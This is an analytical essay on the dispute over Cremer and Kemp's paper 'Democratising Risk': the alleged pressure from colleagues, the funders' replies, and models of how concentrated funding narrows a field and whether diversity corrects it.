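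A passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper fits the charge better. He considered technologies that could end intelligent life, such as tiny robots that destroy the biosphere, and argued that a country's decision alone to develop one outside international control must count as aggression and would justify pre-emptive action. Cremer and Kemp kept both examples in their 2024 chapter, along with a footnote in which they insist that the surveillance essay was more than an innocent thought experiment. They put the accusation more strongly in a new list of highlights at the start of the chapter, where they wrote that existential risk studies as a whole, no longer just its techno-utopian part, "currently poses a high level of 'response risk'".

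### Putting the choices to a vote

To address both biased values and dangerous solutions, Cremer and Kemp want more varied researchers in the field, and they want its policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and require approval from ordinary citizens, who will bear the risks. They argue that everyone has a stake in the human future, that diverse groups judge better, and that voters restrain extreme measures. As evidence of this restraint, they cite research finding that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons. They think it vanishingly unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation.

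Voters' caution can also do harm, and Cremer and Kemp come close to admitting this when they note that many people consider the public far too risk-averse about nuclear power. A country that democratically rejects nuclear power and burns more coal instead has created a response risk. The commenter who makes grants could not tell what it would mean to "democratise research", since presumably nobody wants randomly chosen citizens to run the studies. Cremer and Kemp are clearer about policy, where the assemblies would judge recommendations that researchers had already made, but they do not say who would convene a global assembly or what would happen if it rejected a recommendation. Rubi raised a problem that matters more to longtermists, which is that future generations have the most to lose from extinction and cannot vote. Cremer's reply did not address it.

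## What happened when the paper was circulated and published?

Cremer and Kemp worked on "Democratising Risk" for about a year, and the quarrel over it began before most of the field could read it. The public record of that year comes mostly from Cremer, who described it in the post announcing the paper in December 2021, in the discussion that followed, and later in the press.

### From a shared draft to version 28

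Cremer was enthusiastic about effective altruism before she became a critic. *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article about the movement, describes a profile of her that the German weekly *Stern* published in 2017, when she was 22. The profile contrasted an "old Zoe", who sold fair-trade coffee and gave the profit to charity, with a new one who had turned to ways of helping that she considered more effective.

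In a comment on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Cremer (posting as CarlaZoeC) recalled that Kemp had written a very early draft of the paper with Emile Torres, who later co-wrote the history of the field in Beard and Hobson's anthology. Cremer was invited to work on it in December 2020. She found the arguments promising but wanted to rewrite the content and tone. She wanted to start a critical discussion inside effective altruism, whereas she thought Torres already wanted to inoculate other people against the movement. Torres had also published large parts of the draft as a short book, which surprised Cremer and Kemp. After several video calls, the collaboration with Torres ended. Cremer and Kemp removed sections that Torres had supplied and cited the book where they thought they should. According to Cremer, Torres agreed to this.

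Cremer and Kemp released the twenty-eighth version of the paper. They wrote that more than 20 reviewers had seen drafts by then, and that they had picked around half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Cremer later said about 30 people had commented, so these counts are rough.

Tone was a constant difficulty, including between the two authors. Cremer said they worked very hard to make the paper acceptable to effective altruists, while readers outside the movement complained that it was too timid. The two authors considered publishing anonymously, or adding respected effective altruists as co-authors to give the paper more credibility, but published it under only their own names.

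Many of the effective altruists who read drafts judged the arguments on their merits, disagreed politely and helped to improve them, just as the movement says its members should. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of lacking academic rigour and of having bad intentions. According to the post, Cremer and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" because of disagreements over whether to publish and over what funders and the criticised authors might do.

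### Three claims about money and fear

The post's most serious passage contains three separate claims:

- Some of the people who had read the paper tried to prevent its publication.
- They did this largely because they feared that it would offend important funders, such as Open Philanthropy, and cost people their grants.
- Funders would in fact punish the authors or their institutes.

Cremer and Kemp said that colleagues had tried to stop the paper, mainly out of fear of losing funding. They did not claim that funders would retaliate, writing, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." By their account, these colleagues were often senior scholars, who explained their worries in private but also told them that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. A scholar could say both without hypocrisy by believing that colleagues welcome criticism and donors do not.

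The claim about preventing publication is hard to assess because it could refer to advice to wait, a hint about somebody's career or an instruction from a superior. Rubi, the commenter who had attacked the paper's treatment of differential technological development, asked what the claim meant and whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". Cremer defended the paper's reasoning in her reply but did not answer either question.

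She said more to another commenter, who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, and was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. She said that some effective altruists with influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs had believed Open Philanthropy would react badly, and had acted on that belief. The alleged pressure is more worrying because it would have come from people with power over careers, but her reply doesn't make clear what they did.

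The claim about motive rests on what the scholars told Cremer and Kemp. People do not always give their real reasons, and a senior colleague who thinks a paper is bad may find it easier to mention a funder's displeasure than to say so. Cremer and Kemp had asked these colleagues why they expected Open Philanthropy to cut them off, and found the answers unconvincing. Cremer added that her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested otherwise. That admission makes her a more credible witness, because someone trying to make the funder look as bad as possible would have had little reason to volunteer it.

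Cremer's complaint holds even if the funder did nothing wrong, because an institute's director can discourage a paper over a mistaken belief about a donor without the donor ever hearing of it. She argued that Open Philanthropy might act perfectly well while researchers lower down the hierarchy did harm by assuming that it would not. A funder can partly remedy this by speaking up to correct the belief. Such mistakes would also matter less if institutes had less to lose from one donor's bad opinion.

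This evidence does not establish the post's claim that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. The post gives no figures. Cremer and Kemp had sought out sceptics, and people who defend a framework closely tied to effective altruism will often be effective altruists. Cremer and Kemp would probably have seen the same pattern even if every reviewer had judged the paper honestly and some had disagreed with it.

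### Other reasons for a hostile review

Cremer named one early reviewer in the discussion, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. She said he had advised the authors to concentrate on a single section and also to compare the techno-utopian approach with the alternatives. She thought these suggestions conflicted. He had also called the draft polemical several times. Cremer noted that the word need not be an insult, but guessed that he had meant it as one.

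Ó hÉigeartaigh joined the thread only because a pseudonymous commenter had hinted that he might be Rubi. Both denied it. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked the moderators to check, and Rubi said the two did not know each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he was on leave and had not read the published version, which he imagined was much better than the draft he had seen. Nothing in the exchange links him to the attempt to stop publication. His reported objections are the sort that referees make about ambitious papers in any field, and Rubi independently complained that the paper tried to do too much, so at least some of the harsh feedback was about the work.

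Torres's early involvement suggests another explanation for the reviewers' hostility. A commenter reported that Torres had acknowledged on Twitter co-authoring a "penultimate version", and asked whether this might have contributed to the paper's reception. Torres had by then become a fierce public opponent of longtermism. If the reviewers knew of the connection, some of them may have been reacting to Torres, which could explain their hostility without the argument or the funders.

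Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, answered that her post described only people who had no information about the early drafting. By the time they saw the paper, she said, it was a completely different text by her and Kemp. By her account, Torres did take part, but much earlier than the word "penultimate" implies. She acknowledged that she did not know who had heard about the three-way collaboration and could not rule out that somebody had told Kemp not to write with Torres. She can therefore say that no reviewer raised the collaboration with her, but some may have known about it.

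She also acknowledged that she had considered how the paper would be received. By early 2021 she had realised that many effective altruists discounted any argument with Torres's name attached, and this was one reason for not keeping Torres as a co-author. The published paper still cites Torres's work by name, so a reader could have noticed the overlap without knowing about the draft.

Cremer allowed that someone might have mentioned Torres, but only as an example of how critics lose opportunities. A reviewer who used Torres as a warning would have been expressing the same fear that the post describes, which would support Cremer's account.

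### The funders answer

Several people with influence over funding soon replied publicly. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote that he was on holiday and had only skimmed the post and paper. He was sorry that people had discouraged the authors from publishing and that the authors had had to worry about funding. He offered to fund or otherwise support critical work on effective altruism, longtermism, or the practical conclusions people drew from them. He gave an email address for suggestions and promised to try to consider them by the end of January.

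A grantmaker called Nick, apparently Nick Beckstead, whose thesis had set out the case for longtermism, said publicly that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" against the authors or their institutions in his decisions, in case this reassured others. The next commenter, apparently Holden Karnofsky, was firmer, writing that whoever had told the authors that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". He was glad the paper was out, thought some of its points were valid, and saw no danger in it that should have made the authors consider withholding it. He suggested making sure the worried scholars saw his comment. The head of EA Funds added that the organisation was interested in funding critiques of popular ideas in the movement.

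These replies address retaliation but not the other two claims. None of the funders said that Cremer and Kemp had made up the pressure from colleagues, and MacAskill accepted their description of it. The replies carry some weight as evidence about retaliation because they came from people who made funding decisions or worked closely with those who did, and because a public promise is embarrassing to break. But a foundation can turn down an applicant without giving reasons, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had broken that promise. Cremer and Kemp also had some protection that a less visible critic would lack, since anyone who punished them after such a public argument would have risked a scandal.

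The commenter about to join Open Philanthropy found it inconceivable that the foundation would cut off a whole institute over one paper. The commenter argued that it had funded the Future of Humanity Institute steadily and had surely paid many scholars elsewhere who disagreed with parts of its agenda. Kemp's centre in Cambridge did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so there was no grant to withdraw. This is a good argument against the most dramatic version of the fear. It is less reassuring for a junior researcher looking for a first post, or for a centre that has no grant but would like one.

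The pseudonymous commenter who had been suspicious of Rubi was not reassured, and said that open disagreement with the status quo would "probably destroy any prospects" of a job or grant from the movement's organisations. This is first-hand evidence that the fear existed outside the group Cremer described, but it doesn't show that the fear was justified, because the commenter named no job or grant that anyone had lost.

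Funders later faced the same problem with other critics. Replying to one set of anonymous criticisms, Karnofsky called it unfortunate that the writers felt they had to hide their names (*All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*). He added that a funder has to make judgements about potential grantees and wants to do so without creating perverse incentives. This assurance is more limited than "no black mark", but probably more realistic, because a foundation that pays for research cannot ignore the quality of what applicants write, including their criticism of the foundation's own ideas.

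### Should weak criticism cost anyone a grant?

Rubi J. Hudson, who commented on the forum as Rubi, agreed that a field is in terrible intellectual health if people lose money and jobs for criticising its dominant framework, and thought a wider range of funders would help. But Hudson considered it "completely valid" for critics' prospects to suffer if their criticism was poor. Hudson also thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would cause harm if people believed them.

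Someone objected that this would give funders a "huge and dictatorial" role, which the paper had warned about. Hudson answered that people shouldn't spend money censoring bad ideas but didn't have to fund their promotion. Hudson considered funding a privilege that researchers should eventually lose if they consistently argued badly, and lose sooner if their arguments also did damage.

Another participant, Guy Raveh, replied that funders should not make agreement with their views a condition of support. Someone objected that an animal rights foundation may prefer applicants who care about animals, and a Christian one may prefer applicants who believe the Bible. Raveh accepted that such preferences were legal and moral, but he doubted whether research done only by people who share an assumption gets as close to the truth as research by people whose funding is unconditional.

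He also described how a reasonable condition for funding could become stricter. A foundation might at first ask only that its researchers think animals matter morally. Since it cannot measure that belief, it keeps judging their work. After some years, without anyone having decided to exclude dissenters, it may in effect be rewarding those who share its more specific opinions, such as that farms should treat animals better rather than stop using them.

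Part of the argument concerned dangerous information. One commenter pointed out that almost nobody would want a funder to support work explaining which biological weapons were likely to kill everyone. Others replied that such work amounts to instructions, whereas Hudson was talking about arguments that people might come to believe. "Democratising Risk" contained no dangerous instructions, as even the commenter who raised the example agreed, so the need to keep dangerous information secret could not justify discouraging the paper.

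Hudson's principle is hard to fault if people can reliably tell weak criticism from unwelcome criticism. Raveh doubted that they could, and Hudson conceded that it was difficult for anyone working within the framework under attack. Hudson also wrote that critics were responsible for making their case as "bulletproofed as possible" and designing it to convince believers in the current framework. That is sensible advice about persuasion, but using it as a test for grants would make the problem worse, because believers would be judging criticism of their own beliefs.

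This problem also applies to the supportive replies from grantmakers. The commenter who makes grant recommendations had promised to count well-argued criticism of orthodoxy strongly in an applicant's favour, but someone still has to decide whether the criticism is well argued. One participant suggested that a long run of rejections would be better evidence of weak work if there were more funders and they relied less on each other's judgement.

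Cremer found it hard not to read Hudson's general remarks as suggesting that she and Kemp deserved to lose their funding. Hudson said they were meant generally and that the paper, though poorly argued, was well within acceptable limits. Hudson added that everybody produces some duds and that the authors' organisations had a record of excellent work. The paper's most persistent critic in the thread therefore opposed any financial penalty for it. But the misunderstanding shows that a discussion of standards can easily sound like a threat when the participants belong to the community that provides the money.

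### After publication

Cremer's later accounts of her treatment are mixed. In the comment about Torres, posting as CarlaZoeC, she wrote that effective altruists had so far been kind to her since the paper came out, and that people had become more aware of self-censorship. She hoped to be a positive example to others who wanted to speak up. She also said that she had been told the paper would damage an institution, and that it was unpleasant to have strangers judge her character from small interactions. She did not report losing a grant or a position.

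FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by effective altruism's major donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022. Two months later, Cremer published *How effective altruists ignored risk* in Vox. The article opens with Bankman-Fried. Cremer recalled telling a podcast in May 2022 that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power", and she urged the movement to become humbler and more decentralised. She made the treatment of her paper part of a broader case about how effective altruists handled power. The collapse showed that the movement had trusted a dangerous donor, but it provided no new evidence about who had tried to stop "Democratising Risk", or why.

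When Milan Griffes shared the article on the EA Forum in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), one reader thought it raised some very legitimate concerns, apart from a few potshots, and hoped Cremer would not break off contact altogether. She had already distanced herself from the community. The 2021 post had presented its authors as members, but after FTX's collapse she wrote, as CarlaZoeC, that she was not an effective altruist and was sick of hearing from effective altruists that she argued in bad faith.

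She also said she had met MacAskill and given him a list of reforms, then emailed him more concrete steps. He told her he was busy and would pass the email to his team, and she heard nothing more. This complaint differs from the one in the original post. Nobody had tried to silence her, but she thought the people who welcomed her criticism had done little with it. She kept making her case in interviews, including Tim Scarfe's *X-Risk, Governance, Effective Altruism*, which covered both the paper and the Vox article.

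### What others can confirm

Anyone can check the paper, the announcement and the funders' promises. Ó hÉigeartaigh confirmed that he had read an early draft, and Cremer confirmed Torres's part in the first draft. The authors' own account is the only evidence for the pressure on them, the reasons their colleagues gave for it and the friendships they lost. The post gives that account on behalf of both Cremer and Kemp, but they were on the same side of the dispute.

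They said that many effective altruists had thanked them privately for taking the risk, and that some agreed with their arguments but did not want to be named. These messages would be useful evidence of a chilling effect if outsiders could read them. Cremer later tried to persuade others to speak to journalists and failed. She attributed this to the time it takes and to the risk, since a source has little control over how a reporter uses a quotation. These people may therefore have stayed quiet for reasons other than fear of funders.

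Cremer withheld the names of the senior scholars out of respect for their privacy and because she wanted people to discuss incentives instead of individuals. This probably discouraged people from looking for culprits, but it also meant that the accused could not give their side without identifying themselves. No reviewer said in the discussion that they had tried to stop the paper or had seen someone else try.

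Nobody produced a case of a funder punishing the authors or their institutes either. The commenter who was about to join Open Philanthropy had spent a lot of time looking for proof that the movement's leaders retaliated against critics, and had found none. That is a reason to doubt that retaliation was common and open, but a weaker reason to doubt Cremer's story, because private advice from a nervous colleague would leave little to find. A draft with dated comments, or one reviewer willing to be named, would be much better evidence.

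## How could a few funders narrow a field, and would diversity correct it?

A funder can narrow a field without punishing anyone. Every funder prefers some work to other work, and when one funder is large enough, the people it turns down have few other places to apply. Critics inside effective altruism have described other pressures that narrow the field: researchers keep quiet, funders follow one another, organisations hire people who share their values, and leaders withhold reasoning they think is too dangerous to publish. None of this requires bad intentions, and some of it saves time and money.

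Cremer and Kemp proposed a more varied field that puts its policy advice to the public. The case for this rests partly on the claim that diverse groups judge better, which mathematicians and philosophers have disputed for years.

### Selection without persuasion

Suppose 100 research teams depend on one funder, and half use one method and half another. In each round, the funder renews the grants of 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. After five rounds, about 30 teams remain in the first group (50 × 0.9⁵) and about 4 in the second (50 × 0.6⁵), so 88 per cent of the surviving teams use the favoured method, although no team has changed its mind or altered a result. If the funder replaces the lost teams in proportion to the survivors, the field stays at 100 teams and the favoured method's share is still 88 per cent.

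Weaker preferences can also narrow a field over time. If two methods start with equal numbers of teams, and funders renew 90 per cent of the teams using one and 80 per cent of those using the other in each round, the favoured method has 64 per cent of the teams after five rounds and 76 per cent after ten.

A student who then counted the experts favoring each method would conclude that most prefer the first. She would be right to follow them if the funder had renewed more of their grants because their work was better, but wrong if the funder merely liked their approach. Because the count would be the same in both cases, a view's popularity is weak evidence of its merits unless we know how the funder chose whom to support.

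Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, trace this process in the history of heart drugs. In 1979 Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent fatal heart attacks, but he warned that the usual drugs could make the problem worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

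Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept recommending the methods he had favoured before he took their money. Researchers with industry funding published a great deal, wrote the textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and eventually even people without it adopted the quicker test. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

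To check that selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 45 per cent of the time. In each round, the researchers test whichever treatment they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. Their methods differ, so a treatment can look more successful in one researcher's trials than in another's. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the methods of an existing researcher, most likely one who runs many trials.

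A company that sells the worse treatment then pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make it appear to work more than 48 per cent of the time. If a researcher who ran 75 trials a round receives money for 100 more, she produces more than twice as much evidence, and her chance of training the next recruit more than doubles. Even small amounts of funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts made it less likely still. Funding cannot change a researcher's beliefs or methods in the model, so corruption does not explain this result. When everyone used the same methods from the start, the company had nobody to select and its money had no such effect.

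Adding an independent funder made matters worse if that funder rewarded the most productive researchers, because the company's money had helped make them productive. It helped only if the funder ignored industry-funded work. A new donor to existential risk research who relies on publication records could make the same mistake by rewarding researchers for publications that the previous donor's money made possible.

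Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how each researcher's methods will turn out, which no real funder does. They simulated 100 scientists and a company that had to learn from the scientists' results which of them to support. The company could still lead the field to the wrong conclusion, and did so more easily when the scientists' methods varied more. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect.

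The comparison with philanthropy is imperfect because a drug company profits from a particular false belief, whereas a donor who wants to prevent extinction would rather know the truth. Such a donor can still choose the wrong method, and the same process will then spread it, but the donor has good reason to change course when evidence shows the method is wrong. In the heart case, researchers could get that evidence by counting deaths.

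### Keeping quiet and following the leader

Cremer described several of these pressures in a 2020 EA Forum post, a year before "Democratising Risk". She wrote that other members shared her worries about the movement but had kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding.

Concentrated funding makes that fear more reasonable, even if the funder is entirely fair. Someone deciding whether to publish a criticism has to consider how likely a funder is to mind and how much she would lose if it did. Offending a funder that supports one job in ten is a nuisance, but if it supports eight in ten, she may have to leave the field, so a slight suspicion that it would mind is enough to keep her quiet. Her colleagues see no objection and may assume that she agrees.

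*EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), by a group of critics within effective altruism, argues that the movement welcomes "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate some project 12 per cent higher, but resists "deep" ones, which question basic methods or prominent people. Its main example is a critique, entered in a criticism contest, that warned the movement about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of damage to their career, and the entry won nothing. That result was embarrassing after FTX collapsed, but one losing entry cannot show how the judges treated deep critiques in general.

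The same critics thought the movement's funders were so closely connected that an applicant who admitted heretical views to one could expect the others to hear of it. Cremer had noticed people moving between organisations that gave money and those that received it. Members often advised small donors to give to central organisations or to funds that would pass the money on. They also considered it humble to defer to leaders who had thought about a question for longer.

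Deference is often sensible. A donor with no staff can save months of work by following a large foundation that has already studied an applicant. But it means that a field can have many donors and very few independent judgements. Suppose the 100 teams have a second funder, and a team survives a round if either funder renews its grant:

- If the second funder copies the first, nothing changes, and the favoured method ends with 88 per cent of the teams.
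- If it has the same tastes but decides independently, about 48 and 21 teams remain after five rounds, and the favoured share falls to 69 per cent.
- If it decides independently and has the opposite tastes, each method keeps 96 per cent of its teams in every round, and the two stay level.

A second donor therefore helps somewhat by looking at applications afresh, and helps much more by wanting different things.

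### Hiring people who agree

Cremer's 2020 post was mainly about "value-alignment", effective altruism's term for sharing the movement's values and outlook. She accepted that it speeds up work, because colleagues who agree on the basics don't have to keep arguing about them. Effective altruists used the term constantly, but she could not find a concise public definition. It seemed to her to mean accepting enough of the movement's ethics, methods, priorities and even diet. *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, a companion to the 2023 critique, likewise argues that the term means a particular package of views, not just the aim of doing the most good.

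In Cremer's account, the preference reinforces itself because leaders hire and fund people who think as they do, and others leave or never join. The movement prizes intelligence, so members puzzled by a leader's decision may worry that objecting will only show they have not understood it. Eventually too few people find an opposing view plausible enough to investigate. She was most concerned about what she called mute assumptions, which people hold without realising they are assumptions.

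As evidence she cited surveys from 2014 to 2019, in which 64 to 81 per cent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, compared with 23 per cent of philosophers. Hiring and funding need not have caused this gap, because a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract people who already judge acts by their results. Also, the surveys covered the movement's members in general, not existential risk researchers in particular.

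Cremer acknowledged that her post drew on her own experience between 2015 and 2020, that she had little data on how differently members thought, and that too much disagreement can make a group dysfunctional. One reader shared her worry about hero worship but thought the remarks she quoted as examples were just the friendly things people say in an online Q&A.

Secrecy makes such a group harder to correct from outside. People in the field use the term "information hazard" for knowledge that is dangerous to publish. Cremer objected that members trusted their leaders to decide what to withhold, and that members assumed the documents those leaders shared privately justified the movement's priorities. An outsider cannot tell whether an unpublished document contains dangerous instructions or only an argument about priorities. If the argument is flawed, the people most likely to notice the flaw may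 never read it.

### The Hong–Page theorem

If these pressures leave a field full of similar people, the obvious correction is to add different ones. Lu Hong and Scott Page make the best-known mathematical argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They imagine an employer who tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random. Under certain conditions the random 20 do better, because the top scorers tend to approach the problem in the same way and get stuck in the same places.

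*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this can happen. There are four possible solutions, and each solver either improves the one she is given or leaves it unchanged.

| Starting solution and its value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
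| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual solver, but a team of ten copies of it still averages 0.75 because every copy gets stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. From a, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 moves from there to c, and Solver 1 then reaches d.

The general theorem needs these conditions:

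- Everyone agrees on the value of every solution, and exactly one solution is best.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it. This is the condition that Hong and Page call diversity.
- One solver has the highest average score.
- The group stops only when none of its members can find an improvement, for example because they take turns and each starts where the last one stopped.
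- The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver, so the same one can be drawn many times.

Under these conditions, there are almost certainly two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, for which a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group of the N₁ best individuals from a random draw of N solvers.

Hong and Page also ran simulations in which solvers searched a circle of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. A solver could look ahead by three distances, each between 1 and 12 points. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53, compared with 92.56 for teams of the ten best. Hong and Page used "diversity" to mean only differences in how people tackle problems, and they warned that groups with varied backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust.

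The political theorist Hélène Landemore made the theorem central to her case for democracy. She argues, roughly, that if variety can matter more than individual ability, a large group of ordinary citizens may decide better than a small group of experts. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) report in *Diversity and Democracy* that people in that debate have typically taken the result to favour democracy over rule by experts. Cremer and Kemp borrow Landemore's definition of an elite, a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce, and conclude that existential risk research is "decidedly elitist". Their argument for democracy also rests on everyone's stake in the future and on voters' restraint, so it would still stand without the theorem.

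### What the critics left standing

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the group can stay stuck. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this, but Thompson thought the repaired theorem was trivial.

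To show why, Thompson used an example with six solvers, one for each face of a die. If you pick a team by rolling the die 50 times, it will almost certainly include all six. If you instead roll it 10,000 times and keep the 50 best results, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of the best solver. The first team wins because it has the best solver and the five others. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, so the theorem isn't useful for hiring decisions. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that scored the maximum on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams, and she concluded that the benefit came from randomness.

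Her criticism of the theorem holds up better than her explanation of the simulation. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with teams of nine. The random team won in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs, even though the best team consisted of nine different solvers, with no copies. They also found that Hong and Page's measure of diversity did not closely track how many different distances a team could try. Teams chosen to cover as many distances as possible clearly beat random ones, so variety did help when it was measured by the distances covered.

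But Grim and colleagues also found a serious limit. In the original simulation, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so the best solver on one problem was merely lucky and is no better than anyone else on the next, whereas a real expert does well on new problems of the same kind. When Grim and colleagues made the values rise and fall more gradually, skill began to carry over, and teams of the best performers usually won. Random teams won again when solvers had a wider choice of distances. On one fairly smooth set of problems, the best performers won with distances from 1 to 12, and random teams won with distances from 1 to 24.

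Romaniega doubts that the theorem's conditions suit politics, because citizens do not share one measure of a good outcome. He proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity under what he considers more realistic assumptions. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models do not reliably show when. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) notes that some studies of real groups have found that diversity helps and others that it hurts. Landemore's broad conclusion needs much more support than the theorem provides, though the narrower point that a team of the best individuals is not always the best team is secure.

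### When mistakes cancel out

Page is also known for a simpler result about predictions, which holds for any set of guesses. If a group's guess is the average of its members' guesses, the group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the group's diversity. Diversity here is the average squared distance of the members' guesses from the group's guess.

Suppose three people guess 10, 30 and 50, and the true value is 25.

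- The average guess is 30, so the group's error is (30 − 25)² = 25.
- The individual errors are 225, 25 and 625, which average 291.7.
- The squared distances from the average guess are 400, 0 and 400, which average 266.7.
- The identity holds, because 291.7 − 266.7 = 25.

The group does far better than its typical member because its low and high guesses partly cancel. More diversity does not always reduce the group's error, because a new member changes the average individual error as well as the diversity. If a fourth person guesses 90, diversity more than triples, to 875, but the average individual error rises even more, to 1,275, so the group's error goes from 25 to 400. If the fourth person guesses 10 instead, the group's average becomes exactly 25, the true value, and its error disappears, even though 10 is a poor guess.

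An inaccurate newcomer can improve a field's combined estimate if her errors run in the opposite direction to everyone else's. If a field's members have read the same books and trained at the same few institutes, their errors probably run in the same direction, and outsiders are more useful to the field than one would expect from their individual accuracy. But nobody can calculate these errors, or how much an outsider would help, without knowing the true value of what is being estimated.

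### How long should a disagreement last?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, whose 2010 model Holman and Bruner adapted, studied what happens when scientists abandon a method too early. As a simple illustration, suppose everyone knows that an established method succeeds 45 per cent of the time, but nobody yet knows that a new one succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Five laboratories each test the new method ten times.

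If the five laboratories pool their results and act together, there is about a 24 per cent chance that they will see 22 or fewer successes in 50 trials. The new method then looks worse than the old one, so all five drop it and nobody collects the data that would have shown their mistake. If each laboratory relies on its own ten trials, it has a 38 per cent chance of dropping the new method, but the chance that all five do so is below 1 per cent, so at least one almost always keeps testing and can persuade the others later.

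Zollman identified two ways to keep rival methods in use for long enough. Scientists can see less of one another's results, or they can start with strong opinions that take a lot of evidence to change. With both at once, the community kept disagreeing and never settled on the truth. As Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto summarise it, he thought diversity was valuable only when it was transient. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2023), a review of such research, extends the lesson to collective problem solving in general.

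A dominant funder can have the same effect as pooling all the results, because when it gives up on a method, that method loses funding everywhere at once. But it can also preserve disagreement by funding five laboratories with different views. Zollman's result depends on how many people can independently decide to continue with a method, so one rich donor who delegates widely may allow more independent decisions than ten donors who copy one another.

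### The case for letting funders choose

Funders have to judge quality, because money spent on a weak method can't go to a better one. In the example with the 100 teams, renewal rates of 90 and 60 per cent may be right. A funder that didn't judge quality would eventually pay for many guesses of 90.

Grim and colleagues found that expertise matters most where skill carries over from one problem to the next. A good engineer who has tested one AI system for dangerous behaviour is likely to be good at testing another, unlike a random citizen. The case for citizens' assemblies is stronger on questions such as how much risk to accept, where experts have no comparable record of success.

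Hudson's objection that future generations cannot vote applies even to an assembly that represents the living perfectly. The theorem does not answer this objection, because it assumes that everyone values outcomes in the same way. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) reports that scientists with different standards can, under some conditions, reach more satisfying results than scientists with the same standards, but people who do not yet exist cannot join the discussion. The objection gives no reason to prefer donors and experts, since future people did not choose them and cannot correct them.

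"Diversity" can also mean either variety within a group or how well the group represents a population. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* separates the two and warns that people draw bad inferences when they confuse them. Cremer and Kemp want both, but the models above are only about variety. An assembly that matched the public exactly might know fewer useful ways of studying AI than five unconventional specialists who don't represent the public.

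### A small field with little feedback

Existential risk research clearly meets most of the conditions in Holman and Bruner's model. Its researchers differed in their methods and assumptions by 2021, a large funder could choose among them, and the people it supported were well placed to train the next generation. It is less clear whether the funder's choices favoured particular conclusions. Answering that requires examining the record of its grants.

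The conditions for diversity to correct a mistake are harder to meet. In Hong and Page's model, solvers can always tell whether a change is an improvement. Nobody can observe whether a policy has lowered the chance of human extinction from 10 per cent to 9, so a researcher who takes over a colleague's proposal may make it worse without either of them noticing. The field's small size is also a problem. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when, among other things, there are many methods to choose from. In a field with few established methods, choosing people at random might add little variety and lose some skill. Deliberately recruiting people with unusual methods is more likely to help.

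Feedback is scarcer on some questions than on others. Researchers can find out within weeks whether a technique catches an AI system misbehaving in a test, so a funder can reasonably back whoever does this best. They have no such test for the probability that AI will kill everyone, or for whether a future without advanced technology would be a catastrophe. On those questions, a funder has more reason to support rival approaches and less reason to trust its own ranking of them. In Zollman's model, scientists eventually agree because results come in, but without such results a disagreement may end only because one side runs out of money.

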